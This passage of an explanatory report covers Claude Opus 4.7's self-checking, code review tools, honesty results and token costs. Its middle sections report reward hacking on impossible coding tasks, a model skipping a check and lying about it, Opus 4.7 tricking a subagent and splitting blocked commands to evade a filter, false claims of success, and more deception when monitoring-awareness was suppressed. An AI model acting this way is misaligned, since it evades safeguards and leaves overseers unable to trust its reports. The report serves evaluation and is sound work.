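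### Rereading, testing and separate review

The easiest way for the model to check its work is to reread its plan or code in its thinking and look for mistakes, which can reveal a fault before any code is written. But the second reading relies on the same assumptions as the first. For example, if the model wrongly assumes that a clock counts in seconds, a value of 1,800 will look correct however many times it rereads the code.

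Running a test is a stronger check because the result doesn't depend on what the model believes, and the same is true of compiling the program or comparing its output with that of a program known to work. Factory probably meant checks like these when it reported "more reliable follow-through on validation steps". It also reported 10% to 15% more task success than with Opus 4.6, but that figure covers whole tasks, so it doesn't show how much the extra validation contributed. Rakuten reported double-digit gains in "Test Quality" on its own benchmark. If that means Opus 4.7 writes better tests, its checks should catch more errors.

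Joe Haddad, an engineer at the web-hosting company Vercel, reported that Opus 4.7 "even does proofs on systems code before starting work", something earlier Claude models had not done. Systems code is the low-level software that other programs rely on. Some of its worst bugs appear only when two operations happen at the same moment, so ordinary tests can easily miss them.

Suppose two parts of a program each need the same two files, A and B, and each locks a file while using it. If one part holds A and waits for B while the other holds B and waits for A, both wait forever. The model could prove that this never happens as long as every part locks A first. Such a proof covers every possible timing, whereas a test covers only the timings that occur while it runs.

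However, the proof applies only to the plan, so the program can still freeze if the model later writes one function that locks B first. Haddad did not say what form the proofs took. If the model only wrote out an argument, it was still relying on its own reasoning. A proof checked by a separate program would be much stronger evidence.

A reviewer that did not write the code can also check it. Anthropic launched the `/ultrareview` command in Claude Code for this purpose on the same day as Opus 4.7. According to Anthropic's *Find bugs with ultrareview*, the command starts several reviewer agents on Anthropic's servers to examine a set of code changes in parallel. The command is now called `/code-review ultra`, with the old name kept as an alias, and Anthropic still calls the feature a research preview.

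The system independently reproduces each bug before reporting it. If a reviewer suspected that reset links never expire, for example, the system would have to confirm the fault first. According to jc-aiwiki's *Source* (2026), a summary of the launch-week documentation, a review took about five to ten minutes. Pro and Max subscribers got three free reviews, then paid $5 to $20 for each additional one. The simpler /review command made a single pass on the developer's own machine and counted as normal usage.

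Ultrareview is a separate product from the model's self-verification, since the developer has to start it. It requires a Claude.ai login and isn't available to people who use Claude Code through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry.

Such a system can be judged by its recall, the share of real bugs it finds, and its precision, the share of its reports that are real bugs. Reproducing each bug improves precision by removing false alarms, but it cannot reveal a bug that no reviewer suspected. More reviewers should improve recall, though less so if they all run on similar models that miss the same bugs. CodeRabbit, which sells code reviews, reported that Opus 4.7 improved its recall by over 10% while precision stayed stable. That result is for code review in general, and a model may be worse at finding faults in its own work.

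### The speech engine written in Rust

The most detailed example in the announcement comes from Sean Ward, chief executive of another customer. He reported that Opus 4.7 had built a text-to-speech engine from scratch, without help, in Rust, a programming language suited to fast software. The work included the neural network that produces the voice, low-level routines that process several numbers at once, and a demo that runs in a web browser.

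The model then fed the engine's audio into a speech recogniser to check that it matched a Python reference version. Ward called the result "months of senior engineering" and said the code was public.

This was a sensible check because the model accepts only text and images, so it couldn't listen to the audio but could read the recogniser's transcript. The transcript also provided evidence from outside the model, and would probably have shown if the engine had produced noise, dropped words or read the wrong sentence. One pass through the recogniser tests the whole chain from text to sound, so it can catch parts that work alone but fail together.

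Ward did not say how the model scored the match. A common measure for transcripts is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the original text

Suppose the model gives both versions a 600-word text. The recogniser makes 12 errors on the Python audio and 15 on the Rust audio, error rates of 2% and 2.5%. The three extra errors could be chance or a small fault in the new engine. In an autonomous run, the model has to decide how large a difference is acceptable in its own work.

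Even identical transcripts would leave much untested. Speech recognisers use context to guess unclear words, so they can still transcribe a slurred word correctly. A transcript also contains little information about whether the voice sounds natural, stresses the right syllables or has a faint hiss, and none about speed, memory use or security.

The comparison would also miss any fault that both versions share. If the Python program reads "Dr." as "doctor" even in a street address, a faithful Rust copy will do the same and pass. Claude could test the neural network more strictly by giving both versions the same input and comparing the numbers they produce at each stage. That would reveal small differences that a speech recogniser ignores, but a person would still have to listen to judge whether the voice sounded good.

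### When the model's checks fail

A test can repeat the misunderstanding that caused the bug. Suppose the model takes "expire after 30 minutes" to mean 30 minutes after the user first opens the link. It writes the code that way, then writes a test that opens the link, moves the clock forward 31 minutes and confirms that the link has stopped working. The test passes, but an unopened link never expires. Anyone who gets into the user's old email could use that link to take over the account.

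Running the same test again would not help. The developer could prevent the error by writing the expected behaviour into the request, or by supplying a test before the model starts. A reviewer who saw only the original request might interpret it differently from the model and notice the problem.

The model can also skip a check because it decides a change is too small to need one, or because it fails to start the test database and just reports that the code "should work". thezvi's summary of the *Opus 4.7 Part 1* material on Mythos Preview includes a case where that model skipped an easy check and lied about it.

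A third danger is reward hacking, in which the model exploits a weakness in the measure of success instead of doing the task. In the password project, the model could delete the failing 29-minute test, or write code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. The tests would then pass even though the links were still broken.

Anthropic measured this with coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, counting how often each model tried to cheat the tests. It then repeated the experiment with an added instruction against such behaviour, the anti-hack prompt. The Opus 4.7 system card gives these rates:

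| Model | Cheated without the prompt | Cheated with the prompt | Fall in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% | 32.5 |
| Opus 4.5 | 45% | 25% | 20 |
| Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% | 17.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 27.5% | 12.5 |
| Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% | 7.5 |

Opus 4.7 cheated less than Opus 4.6 only when the prompt told it not to cheat, which is consistent with Opus 4.7 following instructions more closely in general. Natural20's *So Anthropic just launched Opus 4.7* describes the low rate with that prompt as the card's clearest single safety advance. Without the instruction, the two models cheated equally often, so the test shows no progress on the launch claim, which is about what the model does on its own initiative.

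The 45% is not an estimate of how often the model cheats in normal work, where an honest solution usually exists. The test may also have been small, since every rate in the table is a multiple of 2.5%, as it would be with 40 attempts per condition. If there were 40, Opus 4.7 cheated five times with the prompt, Mythos Preview eight times and Opus 4.6 fifteen times. The gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview could then easily be due to chance, while the gap between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 would be less likely to be.

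The anti-hack prompt includes instructions not to change tests to force a pass and to report failures honestly. Developers can add similar wording to their own instructions, but copying the whole prompt might stop Opus 4.7 from running tests on its own. The prompt also forbids any command the user has not explicitly requested, and Opus 4.7 takes instructions literally. A developer who wants both honesty and self-verification should say that the model may run tests.

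Separate agents and filters do not always stop a model from getting around restrictions either. The system card describes a run in which a faulty setting kept Opus 4.7 from editing a file. Its subagents refused to make the edit because it was outside their assigned tasks, so the model planned to "trick" one of them and persuaded it to make the change. In other cases, the model split a blocked command into fragments to get past a filter. Anthropic found this kind of evasion in fewer than 0.01% of responses in its internal monitoring.

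### Reports of success that the evidence does not support

The model can write that everything works even after a check fails. People who tried Opus 4.7 inside Anthropic before its release noticed that it occasionally misled them about its earlier actions, especially by claiming success on tasks it had not fully completed. The system card reports this observation from pilot use but gives no measured rate.

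According to thezvi's summary of the card's wider results, Opus 4.7 is more honest and factually accurate than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but much less so than Mythos Preview. Hex, another customer, reported a related improvement, saying that Opus 4.7 correctly reports missing data instead of filling the gap with plausible but wrong values.

One of Anthropic's honesty tests measures how often the model corrects a user whose question contains a false assumption. Opus 4.7 did so 77.2% of the time. The test was not about coding, but failing to correct false assumptions could matter there too. If a developer asks the model to fix a bug "in the email code" when the fault is in the database, a model that accepts the assumption may change and test the wrong part.

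Input hallucinations are false statements about material the model has been given. On two tests for them, Opus 4.7 avoided the error 89.5% and 91.8% of the time, compared with 84.8% and 93.8% for Mythos Preview. These figures don't measure how often a model's "tests passed" messages are true.

Another experiment gives some reason to doubt honesty scores. Anthropic suppressed internal patterns linked to Opus 4.7's sensitivity to being monitored. thezvi reports that the model was then sometimes deceptive, for example making up data or inserting a fake vulnerability into a codebase. The rate remained low, but the result suggests that the model behaves better partly because it expects to be watched. It may therefore look more honest in tests it recognises as tests than it is in ordinary use.

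Developers can check the model's report against the record of the run. If the model writes that all tests pass, the record should include a tool call that ran them after the last edit and showed no failures, like the second test run in the auth.ts example. A claim with no matching tool call is unverified.

### Checking in later models

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 describes that model as far less likely than any earlier one, including Opus 4.7, to leave flaws in code unreported. The problem persists in the newer model, however. The card lists five examples of Opus 4.8 falling short of human researchers, and two are labeled "Cheap verification skipped".

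Opus 5 verifies its work without being told to, so old instructions to double-check cause "over-verification", and Anthropic advises developers to remove them. For example, if a team's standing prompt says to run every test and review the result before finishing, the model might repeat the whole process after correcting a typo in a comment, and the team would pay for it. Anthropic also recommends stating the limits of narrow tasks explicitly.

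The instructions for moving from Opus 4.7 and from Opus 4.8 both include this advice, which suggests that prompts written for Opus 4.7 often still contained such reminders and that Opus 4.7 checked its work less reliably than Opus 5 does. Naming the test to run is a reasonable precaution for anyone still using Opus 4.7.

Anthropic has also developed more direct tests of honest reporting. Anthropic (2026) gave Sonnet 5.5 records of training sessions in which Claude had hidden code changes from the automated grader, and asked it to summarise the work. The request did not mention the hidden changes. Sonnet 5.5 disclosed them 96.2% of the time, about as often as Opus 5.5 and more often than the other Claude models tested. About one summary in 26 still omitted the changes, which were what the user most needed to know about.

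Tests of real office work show that models still struggle to judge their own results. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks from their own jobs at Epoch AI. In one, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It read the results but did not question its set-up, so it presented the failures as a key finding about those models' abilities.

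Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including newer versions of both, met the standard Epoch expects of its staff.

### What people still need to review

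Human review is becoming harder to provide. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that code output per engineer tripled in a year and that reviewing became a bottleneck. Customers said that many changes got only a quick skim. At the Opus 4.7 launch, Anthropic also extended auto mode to Max subscribers. In this mode, Claude approves its own actions during longer tasks, so a developer may not see the work until it is finished.

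Reviewers with limited time should read the tests before the code. They should check whether the tests match what they meant by the request, because the model cannot discover a misunderstanding by testing against its own interpretation. In the password project, a developer who read the expiry test would see that it opens the link first and could ask what happens to a link that nobody opens. Reviewers should also look closely at any existing test that the model changed or deleted.

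A person should approve a change to login security or a command that deletes customer data, even if every check passes, because a missed error could do lasting harm. Someone also has to judge qualities that no test covers, such as the sound of a synthetic voice or the clarity of a design.

Other work needs less attention. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. An error in a simple chart is easy to see and fix, whereas a fault in a password system may stay hidden until someone exploits it.

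## What the changes do to token use and cost

A token costs the same on Opus 4.7 as on Opus 4.6, but the same job can take more tokens. Anthropic estimates that the new tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, produces up to about 35% more tokens from the same text. The model also thinks more at higher effort levels, especially late in an agentic run, and a large image uses up to about three times as many tokens as before. But Opus 4.7 sometimes finishes a task with less output or fewer failed attempts, so a completed task can still cost less.

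### The new tokenizer

A tokenizer splits text into fragments, called tokens, from a fixed vocabulary. A common word may be one token, while a rare word takes several. Anthropic says Opus 4.7's new tokenizer turns the same text into roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before, depending on the content. The company also says the tokenizer "improves how the model processes text", but doesn't explain what changed.

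The day after the launch, a blog post titled *opus 4.7* (2026) compared the old and new token counts for 53 languages and 12 types of data:

| Content | Change in tokens |
| --- | --- |
| Names in code such as getUserByEmail | +51% |
| English prose | +31% |
| Source code | +22% |
| Markdown, the plain-text format of files like CLAUDE.md | +21% |
| JSON, digits and blank space | None |
| Russian, Arabic, Hebrew, Hindi, Chinese, Japanese and Korean | None |

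The post's explanation is that Anthropic removed long English fragments from the vocabulary. Many tokenizers build their vocabulary from very short fragments by repeatedly merging pairs that often occur together. Without the longest merges, English words break into more tokens, while token counts stay the same for languages that had few long fragments. This fits the results, but it is an outsider's guess.

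Some common material exceeds Anthropic's range. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, counted Opus 4.7's own system prompt with both tokenizers and got 7,335 tokens with the new one and 5,039 with the old one, a ratio of 1.46. Another test, summarised by daily.dev, found ratios of 1.325 to 1.47 for typical Claude Code material, such as project instructions, code changes and error messages. Teams that work in English should therefore plan for the top of the range or slightly more. They can also measure their own prompts before upgrading with Anthropic's token-counting service, which accepts either model.

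The tokenizer also affects limits measured in tokens. When the same text takes 1.35 times as many tokens as on Opus 4.6, the 1-million-token context window holds only as much text as about 740,000 tokens did on that model. A max_tokens value copied from Opus 4.6 also cuts off the output after less text.

### One run on both models

Suppose an agentic run reads text that came to 200,000 input tokens on Opus 4.6, looks at twenty 4K screenshots and writes 40,000 output tokens. The table uses the top of Anthropic's tokenizer range and ignores caching and the resending of earlier messages.

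| | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7, same output | Opus 4.7, double output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text input | 200,000 tokens, $1.00 | 270,000 tokens, $1.35 | 270,000 tokens, $1.35 |
| Twenty screenshots | 31,200 tokens, $0.16 | 95,680 tokens, $0.48 | 95,680 tokens, $0.48 |
| Output | 40,000 tokens, $1.00 | 40,000 tokens, $1.00 | 80,000 tokens, $2.00 |
| Total | $2.16 | $2.83 | $3.83 |

The bill rises by 31% if output stays at 40,000 tokens and by 78% if a higher effort level doubles it. The middle column somewhat understates the cost of Opus 4.7, because the new tokenizer applies to output too. The same text and thinking as before could come to 54,000 output tokens, which would bring the total to $3.18.

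Shrinking the screenshots to 1920×1080 saves 21 cents. Shrinking them to 1456×819, the size Opus 4.6 received, saves 32 cents but loses the extra detail. Lowering the effort level saves more than either, a dollar, if it brings output back from 80,000 to 40,000 tokens.

With the smaller 1920×1080 screenshots and the lower effort level, the run costs $2.62, still 46 cents more than on Opus 4.6. Most of that difference comes from the tokenizer, which developers cannot switch off. To match the old price, the model would have to finish the run in about 21,500 output tokens, or the developer would have to send less text.

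### Task budgets and max_tokens

Anthropic launched task budgets in public beta alongside Opus 4.7. A task budget is an advisory token allowance for a whole agentic run. Anthropic's servers insert a running count of the tokens left so the model can plan its work accordingly. The model gets no countdown for max_tokens, the hard limit on each request.

The developer adds the budget to output_config, next to the effort level:

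```json
"output_config": {
  "effort": "high",
  "task_budget": {"type": "tokens", "total": 100000}
}
```

The request also needs the beta header `task-budgets-2026-03-13`. The smallest budget the API accepts is 20,000 tokens.

Anthropic's *Task budgets* works through a security audit with a budget of 100,000 tokens. The run takes three requests:

| Request | New tokens counted | Budget left |
| --- | --- | --- |
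| 1 | 5,000 for thinking and a tool call | 95,000 |
| 2 | 2,800 for the tool's result, 4,000 for more thinking and another call | 88,200 |
| 3 | 1,200 for the second result, 6,000 for the final report | 81,000 |

A task budget is only a rough guide to what a run will cost. The countdown includes each message only once, but the bill also includes the messages resent with each request. The countdown also counts a token of tool results the same as a token of output, although output costs five times as much. At full price, the roughly 20,800 input tokens in this example cost 10 cents and the 15,000 output tokens cost 38 cents.

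As the budget runs low, the model thinks less, concentrates on the most important work and tries to finish with a summary of its findings or progress. It may go over the budget if stopping in the middle of an action would be more disruptive than completing it. If the budget is clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding, the model may refuse the task, attempt only a small part of it or stop early. Anthropic advises developers who see unexpected refusals to raise the budget before looking for other causes.

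To choose a budget, developers can first run typical tasks without one and record how many tokens each uses. Anthropic suggests starting at the 99th percentile, the amount that all but 1% of the tasks stay under. A budget at that level gives most runs enough tokens to finish and mainly limits the rare very long ones.

Developers can also use an optional `remaining` field to tell the API how much of the budget is left. It is meant for harnesses that replace old messages with their own summary, since the server can then no longer count the tokens used earlier. Lowering the value on every request breaks the prompt cache, and if the harness still resends the full history, the countdown falls too fast and the model stops early.

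A task budget covers the work that follows one user message. According to the current edition of Anthropic's *Task budgets*, the next message starts a new budget, although older messages still in the conversation count against it. It therefore doesn't cap the cost of a long chat. For a strict limit, developers can combine a task budget with max_tokens and have the harness stop the run after a set number of requests.

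Effort controls how thoroughly the model handles each step, while a task budget limits the work as a whole. Anthropic's documentation has no figures on how closely Opus 4.7 keeps to a budget. Claude Code doesn't support task budgets, so its users have to rely mainly on the effort level.

### Independent measurements of token use

Token use improved at every effort level in Anthropic's internal coding evaluation, and Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.7* (2026) offers some independent support. It compares Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.6 on the company's full set of benchmarks, with both models at max effort. Opus 4.7 used 102 million output tokens, 35% fewer than the 157 million for Opus 4.6, and scored four points higher. The total cost of running the benchmarks fell by 11%, from $4,970 to $4,406.

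At $25 per million tokens, output accounts for about $3,925 of the older model's cost and $2,550 of Opus 4.7's. The remaining cost, for input, rose 78%, from about $1,045 to $1,856. The tokenizer accounts for only part of this increase, so Opus 4.7 probably also processed more text during the tests. Artificial Analysis did not apply the discount for cached input, which would have reduced the dollar increase.

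The 11% saving depends on the baseline. It comes from two figures that Artificial Analysis (2026) published side by side in April. In February, Artificial Analysis had reported only 58 million output tokens and $2,486 for Opus 4.6 at the same effort level, and its April article doesn't explain the difference. April's cost for Opus 4.7 is 77% higher than February's for Opus 4.6.

Records of ordinary use point to higher costs. *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer* (Summerville) examines over a million requests from OpenRouter users who switched from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. For each request, OpenRouter records Anthropic's token count and its own, which follows a fixed rule of mostly four characters to a token. Comparing the two counts shows how much the new tokenizer added, even when the prompts differ. The last column shows the change in cost for a fixed amount of text.

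| Prompt length, OpenRouter tokens | More tokens from the tokenizer | Median length of reply | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 2,000 | 45% | −62% | −1.6% |
| 2,000–10,000 | 42% | +4% | +27.2% |
| 10,000–25,000 | 34% | +30% | +25.2% |
| 25,000–50,000 | 32% | +13% | +21.3% |
| 50,000–128,000 | 32% | +19% | +11.9% |
| Over 128,000 | 33% | +26% | +15.3% |

At launch, Anthropic described Opus 4.7 as less wordy by default than its predecessor, with shorter answers to simple questions, but a week later it called the model "quite verbose". Summerville's data help reconcile the two statements, because replies to short prompts became much shorter while replies to long prompts became longer.

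Summerville attributes the smaller cost increases on long prompts to caching, because most of the additional tokens came from the cache at a 90% discount. But caching had also lowered costs before the switch, so if the number of tokens of every kind grew by a third, the bill would grow by a third with or without a cache. A rise of only 15% suggests that the users who switched also got a larger share of their input from the cache, or changed how they worked in some other way.

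Jellyfish's *The Opus 4.7 Tokenizer Tax* comes closer to measuring the cost of finished work. The company analysed data from 17,000 Claude Code users who had switched models, adjusting for the type and amount of work each developer did. Switching was associated with a 17% increase in cost on average, and the increase was smaller for people whose sessions contained more thinking.

Jellyfish calls this increase a tokenizer tax, but Claude Code also moved many users to xhigh effort at the launch, so the 17% may partly reflect that new default. The model's efficiency may also have offset part of the tokenizer's effect. The figure is a better estimate of what upgrading cost these users than of the tokenizer's effect alone.

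### Cost per token, per request and per completed task

These results measure different things. The price per token did not change, but sending the same text costs more because the tokenizer now splits it into more tokens. The cost of a request also depends on how much the model thinks and writes, and the cost of a task depends on how many requests and attempts it takes.

If a developer repeats a task until it succeeds, and every attempt has the same chance of success, then on average:

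cost per completed task = cost per attempt / success rate

If Opus 4.6 succeeds half the time in the example run, at $2.16 per attempt, each success costs $4.32. If Opus 4.7 succeeds 70% of the time at $2.83 per attempt, each success costs $4.04, even though each attempt is 31% more expensive. If Opus 4.7's output doubles, raising the cost to $3.83 per attempt, it has to succeed about 89% of the time to match Opus 4.6's cost per success.

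Two customers Anthropic chose to quote reported savings of this kind. Replit said it got the same quality at lower cost, and Notion reported 14% better results on complex workflows with fewer tokens. Neither gave a cost per task. Teams whose tasks already succeeded nearly every time on Opus 4.6 have little to gain this way and are more likely to just pay more.

Opus 4.7 does extra reasoning after each user message, which a single-prompt test misses. Users who reveal their requirements one at a time therefore pay for extra reasoning at every turn. Anthropic advises users to describe the whole task in the first message, including the constraints and relevant files, and to ask their questions together.

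Long sessions also involve a lot of rereading. In the test summarised by daily.dev, the tokenizer's effect on an 80-turn Claude Code session was roughly 20% to 30%, mainly because of cache reads. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for these reads on Opus 5.5 and $0.50 on Opus 4.7, so switching to Opus 5.5 could make a long session considerably cheaper.

### Usage limits for subscribers

Claude subscribers pay a fixed monthly price and have usage limits that reset every five hours and every week. Higher token use makes them reach those limits sooner, and some complained about this shortly after the launch. *Opus 4.7 Released!*, a collection of Reddit comments from launch day, includes a complaint about Claude Code rather than the model itself. Claude Code attached a malware reminder to every file the model read, and the model spent tokens acknowledging it each time.

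Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, wrote on X that Anthropic had raised limits for all subscribers "to make up for the increased token usage". He did not say by how much, so it is unclear whether the increase fully offset the extra usage. Cherny also shared a notice from Anthropic's developer account about a bug that had applied the wrong limits to long requests on Opus 4.7. Anthropic fixed the bug and reset everyone's five-hour and weekly limits.

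Users had also complained before the launch that their limits drained too fast. Anthropic believes this had a different cause, the Claude Code bug that deleted the model's earlier thinking. Each deletion changed the stored conversation, so the API could no longer read it from the cache. Anthropic reset all subscribers' limits again on 23 April, when it published its findings.

In May, Anthropic announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it was doubling Claude Code's five-hour limits on its Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise plans. It also stopped lowering the limits for Pro and Max users at busy times and raised API rate limits for Opus models. Anthropic announced these changes alongside a deal for all the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips.
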